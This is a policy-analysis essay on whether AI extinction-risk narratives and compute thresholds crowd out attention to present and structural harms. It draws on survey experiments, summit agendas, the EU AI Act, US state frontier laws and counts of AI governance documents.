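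*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which Weber co-wrote, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As Covid took up more attention, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The paper concluded that attention to threats may be finite but that there is little evidence of a limit on worry.

Worry about one threat can even spread to others, an effect psychologists call affect generalisation. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The gap remained after adjusting for age, sex and region. However, the survey was conducted only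 once, with no pre-war figures, and anxious people may give high answers to both questions.

A new crisis may weaken policy on another problem more easily than it reduces worry about that problem, so people can stay just as worried while their government does less. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite experiments by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning Covid or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, although another experiment, in Germany, found no such drop from the war. *Unveiling the global nexus* cites evidence that the pandemic delayed climate policy itself.

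Two risks from AI also have more in common than climate change and a virus do. Someone alarmed by a story about rogue AI may start reading other stories about AI, including ones about hiring software. A parliament may set up an AI committee because of extinction warnings and then hear mostly about jobs from its witnesses. These possibilities make spillover more plausible for AI than for Covid and climate, but researchers still have to check whether it happens.

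### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the most direct test so far. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

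Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses.

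The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck, so these p-values are adjusted for the number of tests.

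| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

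The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, which shows that they had absorbed what they read. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and most of the estimated effects on that concern are slightly positive. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result does suggest that concern about catastrophe distracts from other harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual cut-off for significance. The third study didn't repeat the finding. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely among its participants, though a drop of 0.1 is possible. The two studies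 also differed in ways that could matter. Half of the second study's participants were British, and everyone in that study rated one harm of each kind, whereas participants in the third rated them all.

The evidence of spillover is no stronger. In the first study, existential-risk headlines also raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, but the effect was smaller in the third study and not significant after adjustment. The experiments support the modest conclusion that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people much less concerned about present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

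The experiments are also better at measuring worry than attention. Survey respondents can rate every harm as very worrying, but an editor can't fit every story on the front page. If Sisco and colleagues are right that attention is limited and worry is not, Hoes and Gilardi found no distraction in worry, where it was least likely to appear.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

An analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023 examined what people and institutions did after warnings of extinction became prominent that spring. Swoboda and colleagues rely on it to argue that present harms are not being ignored. Its author, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the camp worried about existential risk, described none of the evidence as conclusive on its own.

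As part of its evidence, the analysis listed President Biden's executive order and bipartisan bills that members of Congress introduced between June and November 2023 on workers' rights, deepfakes, electoral interference and other present concerns. These bills show that members still had such problems in mind. But introducing a bill takes much less of Congress's time than passing one, so the list is little help in judging whether the bills were competing for a place on the decision agenda.

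The most ambitious part of the analysis used Google search data from January 2022 onwards. General interest in AI increases searches for nearly every AI topic, so a simple correlation would make talk of extinction seem to increase interest in the other topics. The analysis therefore used a causal model in which general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and each other topic. It then estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in each other topic after accounting for general interest in AI.

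The model covered 14 topics, people and organisations. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies), interest in copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3. A shift of 0.3 is roughly a move from the 50th to the 62nd percentile. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4, and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. The other ten effects could not be distinguished from zero.

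These estimates are right only if no hidden cause affects both existential-risk searches and searches for the other topic, which is hard to believe. Suppose authors sue an AI company in a week when nobody is writing about extinction. Copyright searches rise while extinction searches stay low, and this can make it look as if extinction talk suppresses interest in copyright. The positive results have a similar weakness. When Geoffrey Hinton warned about AI, reporters asked his critics to respond, and readers looked those critics up. Searches for Bender may have risen because she was arguing about extinction, without anyone learning more about the harms she studies.

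Searches for copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher after existential risk became prominent than in the months just before. If the model is right, they would have risen even more without the extinction debate.

The other evidence showed no sign of a decline. Critics who focus on present harms kept gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around the time extinction was in the news. Grants did not fall either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

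Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so money awarded in August 2023 may reflect priorities from before the extinction debate. The whole analysis covers less than a year after that debate became prominent, and it predates California's frontier law and most other compute thresholds. It is reasonable evidence against an immediate collapse in attention to present harms, but a gradual shift in what funders and officials consider important would have taken longer to appear.

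### The agendas of the AI summits

Summits record official attention more directly, because a host government must choose what delegates discuss. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, best supports the critics. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries discussed with each session's chair, the first day had eight roundtables, four of them about risks. Three of these covered misuse of frontier models, including for biological and cyber attacks, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered crime, elections and global inequality.

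The Effective Altruism Forum analysis counted the first three sessions as related to existential risk and treated this as some evidence of crowding out. That count is broad, since delegates discussed existential risk from AI by name only in the session on loss of control. They concluded that current models posed no such risk but that nobody could rule it out for future ones. They also discussed keeping some decisions away from AI altogether and avoiding overreliance on it, both of which bear on gradual disempowerment. In another session, scientists warned that AI could concentrate power as the internet had.

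CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* said the summit brought long-term risks to the forefront of the safety discussion, and Computer Weekly reported that more than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations strongly criticised the event. The organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or mass automation, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. Whether the summit's narrow agenda displaced work on these problems depends on whether those processes and governments then addressed them.

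The emphasis didn't last. Computer Weekly reported that the interim scientific report that came out of Bletchley covered large-scale unemployment alongside terrorism and loss of control. At Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety as themes, although the best-known result was a set of safety commitments by 16 AI companies. France dropped "safety" from the title of its February 2025 meeting in Paris, the AI Action Summit, and made the future of work one of its five themes. India organized its February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi around people, planet and progress.

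The later summits focused less on catastrophe than Bletchley did, which suggests that Bletchley did not commit governments to a catastrophe agenda. But structural risk did not gain all the attention that catastrophe lost, since Paris and New Delhi also focused heavily on investment and AI adoption. The hosts' priorities probably explain much of the change. A government that wants to attract data centres has reasons to talk less about extinction, and the same reasons may make it reluctant to talk about how automation could harm workers.

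### Which messages reach the public

Extinction warnings may also move too few people to crowd out much concern about other harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Few people ever searched for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

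Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public. They take extinction seriously, but they suggest that campaigners talk about work, relationships and mental health instead, and hope that the resulting pressure will produce structural measures against AI risks more generally. A message that does well in a test may not bring anyone to a protest. If campaigners follow this advice, though, concern about catastrophe will lead to more publicity about everyday harms. That publicity could still lead to a law that deals mainly with frontier models, so a critic would want to know what the campaigners ask for once they have people's attention.

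Gradual disempowerment has begun to get some press coverage too. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced it to a general audience as a problem to prepare for now. The headline uses the language of catastrophe to interest readers in a slow process, much as the researchers who proposed the theory do when they call it an existential risk. The reporter, Shaun Raviv, held a fellowship funded by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports coverage of AI. Donors can therefore fund more AI reporting, so AI stories compete less for space than they would if the number of pages were fixed. But this is a single article, and its headline implies that most readers have never heard of the idea.

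### From citizens to legislators

The experiments are fairly good evidence that short-term exposure to extinction warnings does little to reduce citizens' concern about present harms. That matters most if public concern drives AI policy, and so far it may not. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. They cite research showing that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. If this holds for AI, the attention of legislators, their staff and the groups that lobby them matters most for compute thresholds.

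Hoes and Gilardi did not study those people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that their results do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention. Legislators may also respond differently from survey participants, because they hear the same warnings many times, often from people who want a particular bill, and have to choose which bills get a hearing.

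Narayanan had once accepted the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's experiments came out, he said that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction among individuals, which the experiments tested, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. He thought the evidence went against the second kind too, because the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order, despite their reluctance to work together. His change of mind carries some weight, but he was judging from examples and had not counted how often one camp's gains had hurt the other.

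An experiment could better test for this trade-off by briefing legislative staff on either extinction or job losses and then asking them to choose three of ten AI bills for hearings. Unlike a rating scale, this would force them to leave some bills out. Researchers could then check hearing calendars and drafting records to see whether staff make the same choices in practice.

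## How compute thresholds decide which risks a law covers

A compute threshold can influence which harms legislators choose to cover in a frontier-model bill. Drafters usually identify models by the FLOP used to train them, then define the risks those models pose, and then require developers to assess, reduce and report those risks. Developers have no duties under the bill for harms outside that definition, however large those harms are.

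A law that uses compute to choose which models it covers could still address any kind of risk. A legislature could, for example, require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a forecast of its effects on employment. But drafters who begin with the most capable models will tend to ask what only those models can do, and help with a biological weapon is a more obvious answer than a slow change in the labour market. Comparing the EU's law with those of three US states helps show how much the threshold itself matters.

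### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act sets duties for all general-purpose models and extra ones for models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, so the threshold alone does not decide the classification.

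The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk broadly. The definition includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", if the harm can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists examples including major accidents, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of discriminatory content. Several structural risks could fit this wording.

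The definition is narrower than it looks because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can process invoices as well as a frontier model can. The loss of clerks' jobs is then not specific to high-impact capabilities, because firms could have replaced the clerks without them. If only frontier models could do the work of accountants, the loss of accountants' jobs might qualify. A harm that ordinary models also cause is therefore hard to bring within the definition, so the reason for choosing certain models also limits which risks the law covers.

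The Act's drafters called 10^25 an initial threshold, and the Commission can amend it as algorithms and hardware improve. Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for updating it automatically, although the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold in about 20 months. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. Because the EU's definition includes societal harms, a higher threshold would mean fewer developers have to consider discrimination or democratic processes, as well as weapons.

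### How the Code of Practice narrowed the list

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains what the systemic-risk duties mean in practice, and companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation and automated AI research. Their third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that companies could choose to consider.

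Civil society groups objected that companies could now treat threats to fundamental rights as optional. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act also protested that a code should not narrow a definition legislators had already agreed on.

The final text of July 2025 names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

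- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples of what to consider include non-discrimination, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. But each signatory decides for itself whether its model poses such a risk to a systemic degree, which it cannot do for the four named risks. A signatory could consider the concentration of power, conclude that its model adds little to it, and do no further work on it.

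The Act's wording gives some support to the shorter list, because discrimination is not obviously specific to high-impact capabilities. Small models and even simple statistical tools can discriminate, and other parts of the Act deal with discrimination directly. Evaluators also have better tests for whether a model can help with a cyberattack than for how it will affect democratic debate. Neither point is a good reason to leave out the concentration of power, since control of the most capable models may be what concentrates it, and the difficulty of measuring a risk is not evidence that the risk is small.

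This is the clearest case of a compute-triggered regime dropping societal risks, but the threshold stayed at 10^25 throughout. The drafters narrowed the list by choosing which risks to name. The focus on high-impact capabilities arguably made that choice easier, but the threshold alone is hard to blame, because it had seemed compatible with a discrimination duty a few months earlier.

### Rules for hiring, credit and public services

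The Act also has rules that depend on an AI system's intended use, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained these use-based rules but no compute threshold. Negotiators later added the threshold and kept the use-based rules.

The uses that count as high-risk include choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, check the quality of their data, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A small program that ranks job applications can fall under these rules even if training it took a trillionth of the compute used to train a frontier model.

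These rules cover much of what AI ethics researchers worry about. The European Commission's *Employment*, a guide to the workplace category, warns that AI may repeat past discrimination in recruitment and that monitoring may undermine workers' privacy. According to the Act's explanatory text, a credit score can determine whether someone gets housing, electricity or a telephone line.

Use-based rules would still not cover most gradual disempowerment, because they protect people from bad decisions but do not preserve the bargaining power people lose when employers no longer need them. If a firm uses AI to decide which clerks to dismiss, the system may be high-risk. If the firm buys software that processes invoices and its managers then dismiss the clerks themselves, the software has not made an employment decision. Similarly, a fair and well-documented hiring tool remains lawful even when very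 few jobs are left to fill.

### Why the use-based rules will apply later

The Act's compute-triggered and use-based duties start on different dates, and the gap grew in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the start date of the rules for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
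|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as some social scoring | February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | No change |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring, credit and benefits | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models were to start a year before those for hiring software. The gap is now 28 months, and some older high-risk systems that public authorities use have until 2030 to comply. Judging by these dates alone, the EU might seem to have put frontier models ahead of people's jobs and benefits.

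The official reasons for the delay don't mention frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it said that member states were late in appointing the authorities and assessment bodies that would apply the high-risk rules, and that technical standards, guidance and compliance tools were missing. Companies would have had to follow the rules without knowing in detail how. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, also cited a heavier compliance burden than expected in a version of the amendment. The Commission wanted to link the start date to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates.

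The amendment also had a wider political motive. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 press release on its adoption, presents it as a step towards a more competitive Europe. The amendment was one of ten packages to simplify EU law, and the others covered subjects such as agriculture, defence and chemicals. Such broad pressure to cut regulation would probably have affected the high-risk rules even if the Act had contained no compute threshold.

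The duties for general-purpose models may have kept their date because they had already applied for three months when the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and because they were easier to start. They involve a few companies and one central regulator, the Commission's AI Office, while the high-risk rules need authorities in 27 countries and standards for products as different as exam software and lifts. Rules on a few large training runs can therefore take effect first even when nobody thinks the risks from those runs matter more.

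A weaker form of crowding out remains possible. The Commission published guidelines for general-purpose models in 2025, but its guidance on high-risk systems was late. If the same officials worked on both, the work on general-purpose models may have delayed the high-risk guidance. The official explanations don't include such a conflict, and it would not explain why the national authorities were also late.

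The amendment also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, effective December 2026, so it was not a general retreat from present harms. That ban depends on what a system does and has no compute threshold.

### Three American states, one definition

The three American laws define risk much more narrowly. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, which it amended in 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

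They also share a definition of catastrophic risk. California's version, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, has three parts:

1. **Scale.** The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
2. **Form.** The harm must arise from a single incident.
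3. **Cause.** In that incident the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

Nearly every important duty depends on this definition. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing their procedures for managing catastrophic risks. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk before releasing a model, and send the state summaries of similar assessments for models they use internally. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees whose work concerns serious safety incidents. They would not protect an economist at one of these companies who found that its products would put half a million people out of work and told the state.

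There are a few exceptions. All frontier developers, including those below the revenue line, must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report certain smaller incidents, such as a loss of control that injures one person. The published facts might help someone studying the labour market, but they don't include how many employers use the model or for what work.

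The states differ mainly in how they enforce these duties. The Illinois reporting times and penalties in this table are from a Senate version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
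| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

The three laws share a definition because New York and Illinois copied California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's earlier text covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, and it set the level of harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes, and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths.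 Illinois also modelled its law on California's. The shared definition therefore mostly reflects one state's judgement about which risks matter, not three independent judgements. Copying also means that a narrow definition can spread without each legislature debating it.

### Why mass job loss falls outside these laws

Suppose a large developer releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Within a year, employers in California use it to replace 200,000 office workers who each earned $60,000 a year. The workers lose $12 billion a year in wages, twelve times the $1 billion in the legal definition. The model was also trained with enough compute for the law to cover it.

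The job losses still don't count as a catastrophic risk. They come from thousands of separate decisions by employers, so there is no single incident. The model has not helped anyone make a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. Future wages also probably wouldn't count as property. A lawyer might argue that they do, since the laws include intangible property, but the argument would still fail on the other conditions. All three states also exclude falls in share value, so an investor's losses in a ruined outsourcing firm wouldn't count either.

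Now suppose an unsupervised agent running on the same model breaks into a bank one night and steals $1.1 billion. This harm costs less than a tenth as much, but it meets every part of the definition.

Lowering the damage figure from $1 billion to $1, or the threshold from 10^26 to 10^20 FLOP, would not make the law cover the workers' job losses, because they would still not be a single incident of a listed kind. Legislators would have to rewrite the definition of risk, which they could do without changing the threshold, for instance by adding a duty to report on how customers use a model at work. So in these states the definition excludes job loss, and the threshold only determines which developers would have extra duties if the definition were wider.

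The threshold would begin to matter after such a change, because employers can also replace clerks with models below it. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Reports on all of them would still omit automation done with smaller models, although a few popular models may account for a large part of all automation.

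California's law also favours revising the threshold over revising the harms it covers. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Officials will therefore review the 10^26 threshold every year, but they have no matching duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the harms covered. In New York and Illinois, the agencies' regular reports may recommend any change to the law.

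The findings at the start of SB 53 suggest that the legislature wanted a narrow law. They mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and give the act's purpose as addressing potential catastrophic risk. With that purpose, the legislature might have defined catastrophic risk in much the same way even if it had selected developers by revenue alone.

### Whether a narrow law prevents a wider one

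Defenders of these laws can reply that a statute about catastrophes need not cover everything, because a legislature can pass another about work or discrimination. The legal texts support this reply, since in all three states the new duties add to existing legal obligations rather than replace them. For example, a Californian employer that uses a frontier model to screen applicants must still obey the state's employment law, even if the model's developer has been careful about biological weapons.

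States have worked on other harms at the same time. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the RAISE Act as unusual because most state AI laws and bills focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. In October 2025, ZwillGen reported that some states were considering frontier-model bills while others were focusing on companion chatbots, mental health treatment or automated decisions. Frontier laws could still prevent broader ones if Congress included both in a bill overriding state law.

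SB 53 includes one measure that goes beyond catastrophic risk. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to AI research. Three of the group's 14 members must represent labour organisations in affected industries, and its report must consider how the cluster can use the existing public workforce. The provision takes effect only if the state funds it, so it doesn't guarantee anyone computing time. But it shows that legislators could address the distribution of AI's benefits in a law with a compute threshold.

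Illinois is a small exception to the claim that a narrow law leaves room for others. Its Senate text gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, not just their catastrophic risks. A city such as Chicago could therefore be unable to require frontier developers to report their models' effects on local jobs, even though the state has no such rule. Illinois cities could probably still regulate how employers use AI, since that rule would apply to employers rather than models. California overrides only local rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so its cities remain free to regulate other effects.

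Defenders also favor thresholds because they spare small developers. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A university laboratory that trains a model with 10^22 FLOP has no duties under any of the three laws, and a start-up that trains one above 10^26 but earns $100 million a year avoids the full framework and, in Illinois, the audit. These exemptions also matter for structural risk, because compliance costs that only the largest companies could afford would help them dominate the market.

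The exemption suits risks that only a few very capable models pose. According to the same California findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and the state may then need further legislation. The exemption already fits job losses poorly, since small developers' products can also replace workers. A law on automation could instead spare small firms by applying only to employers above a certain size.

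## What AI laws and policy documents actually cover

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois get a lot of press, but US state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025. If compute rules had pushed structural risk out of AI law, they would probably take up a good deal of the text. Researchers have counted enough documents to show roughly how much space compute rules and structural risks each get. It is harder to tell whether structural risks get less space than they used to, because most of the counts begin too late.

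### A thousand documents and one language model

The largest count uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts. The Emerging Technology Observatory runs it as a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to its *Documentation*, the archive aims to hold every federal AI law and regulation enacted or proposed since 2020. Staff collect state and foreign documents ad hoc, so these may not be representative.

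The archive's rules about what counts as a document affect any total. Screeners exclude laws of general application, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but can include guidance applying that act to AI. They also split up very large statutes. For example, they enter the AI provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets US defence policy, as separate documents. A section requiring the Coast Guard to report on unmanned vessels therefore counts as one document, and so does California's SB 53.

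The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks, worked with CSET to find out which risks these documents cover. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which a language model read more than 950 documents and rated how well each one covered every entry in MIT's list of risks. The researchers compared five candidate models with six human reviewers on six documents and, CSET reports, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5.

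CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), an update released in April 2026, includes over 1,000 documents. According to a newsletter summary, learnbydoingwithsteven (2026), *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team replaced its five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one (no coverage, minimal coverage, good coverage) and rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident.

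The comparison with human reviewers covered only six documents, which gives little reason to trust the model's ratings of rarely covered risks. If 2% of all documents dealt with the devaluation of human work, the chance that six picked at random would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. The comparison could easily have shown that the model recognises privacy rules without testing whether it recognises rules about work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still running a systematic validation study and uses spot checks in the meantime.

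One known error is that the model tends to label documents as covering "governance failure", meaning weak or outdated regulation, when they use phrases such as "risk management". An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned against relying on that category's high rank.

### The most and least covered risks

The MIT AI Risk Initiative names these five categories at each end of its 2026 ranking:

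| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralization |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

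The right-hand column supports part of the critics' argument. Few documents cover devaluation of human effort or centralization of power, which are both close to what theorists of gradual disempowerment fear. The result also looks stable, since the same three categories (AI welfare, multi-agent risks and economic devaluation) ranked lowest in the pilot, before the team changed the scale and the instructions. Over-attribution by the model is unlikely to explain the low coverage, because it would tend to make neglected risks look better covered than they are.

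The left-hand column doesn't fit the rest of the critics' argument. The top five include privacy and transparency, which AI ethics researchers have worked on for years. They don't include weapons and mass harm or AI systems that pursue goals of their own, although MIT's list has a separate entry for each. The entry for inequality and declining job quality, which are structural harms, is not among the five least covered.

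A ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are. The lowest-ranked category might appear in 5 documents or in 100, which would lead to different conclusions about how neglected it is.

Defence law probably explains much of the emphasis on security. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from defence authorization acts. Security was the most common risk concept, and more than half of the documents about it dealt with cybersecurity. Congress would have written many of these provisions regardless of anyone's views on large training runs, because militaries worry about their equipment being hacked.

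Most of those 147 documents commission studies, assess impacts, fund research or bring people together, and very few put concrete requirements on AI systems. Some of the studies are about structural questions, such as how smart manufacturing technology affects factory jobs. Federal law has therefore had few binding rules on most AI risks, not just economic harm.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Sectors Covered* shows a similar tilt by industry. Public administration, scientific research and national security get the most coverage. Hotels and restaurants, property, and "management, administration and support services", which includes much outsourced office work, are among the least covered. The invoice clerks who lose their jobs to a cheap model would often fall in that last group. But the classifier relies heavily on documents naming a sector, so it could miss a general rule on automated decisions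 that applies to hotels without mentioning them.

### Other reasons for the gap

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an April 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached a similar result by a very different method. It scored 21 prominent laws and policy documents, including the EU AI Act, international declarations and companies' own safety policies, against 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 means the document ignores the risk, 1 means it mentions the risk, 2 means it has specific provisions, and 3 means those provisions are backed by enforcement.

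| Type of risk | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

Here catastrophic risks score higher than economic ones, and the score for alignment and control is more than three times the economic score. One reason is that the author chose the instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI. Company policies also raise the alignment score. Anthropic's policy scores 2.3 on alignment and control and 0.3 on economic risks, and Google DeepMind's scores 0.0 on economic risks. These policies are firms' voluntary commitments to manage their own models, so they don't show what legislators chose to do.

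The post attributes the gap to what institutions already know how to do. AI labs test models and publish safety reports, so policymakers can ask for more of both. Responding to labour displacement requires labour ministries, schools and benefit systems to act together, and no system exists for coordinating them. The MIT team's compatible explanation is that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is and how easily it fits existing legal concepts. This would explain why, along with economic harms, the least covered topics include multi-agent risks and AI welfare, which frontier-model policy has not obviously displaced. Crowding out by compute rules would not explain that pattern.

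AGORA's scope adds to the appearance of neglect because many institutional remedies belong in general law. If a state made unemployment benefits more generous because its officials expected office jobs to disappear, AGORA would leave out the statute if it didn't mention AI. A merger rule that stopped one company from buying up its rivals' data centres could be missing for the same reason. Rules about model safety nearly always mention AI, so they are included.

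### How many rules use a compute threshold

Few laws in force use compute thresholds. MIT's classifier checked each document for ten terms that define which systems it covers, including "compute threshold". According to learnbydoingwithsteven, most documents refer broadly to AI systems or AI models, and few refer specifically to frontier or foundation models.

The best-known compute thresholds with legal force appear in five documents. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, names two of them, the EU's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The other three are the state frontier laws. Five documents are about 0.5% of a collection of 1,000, and even if ten times as many enacted documents used a threshold, the share would be only 5%.

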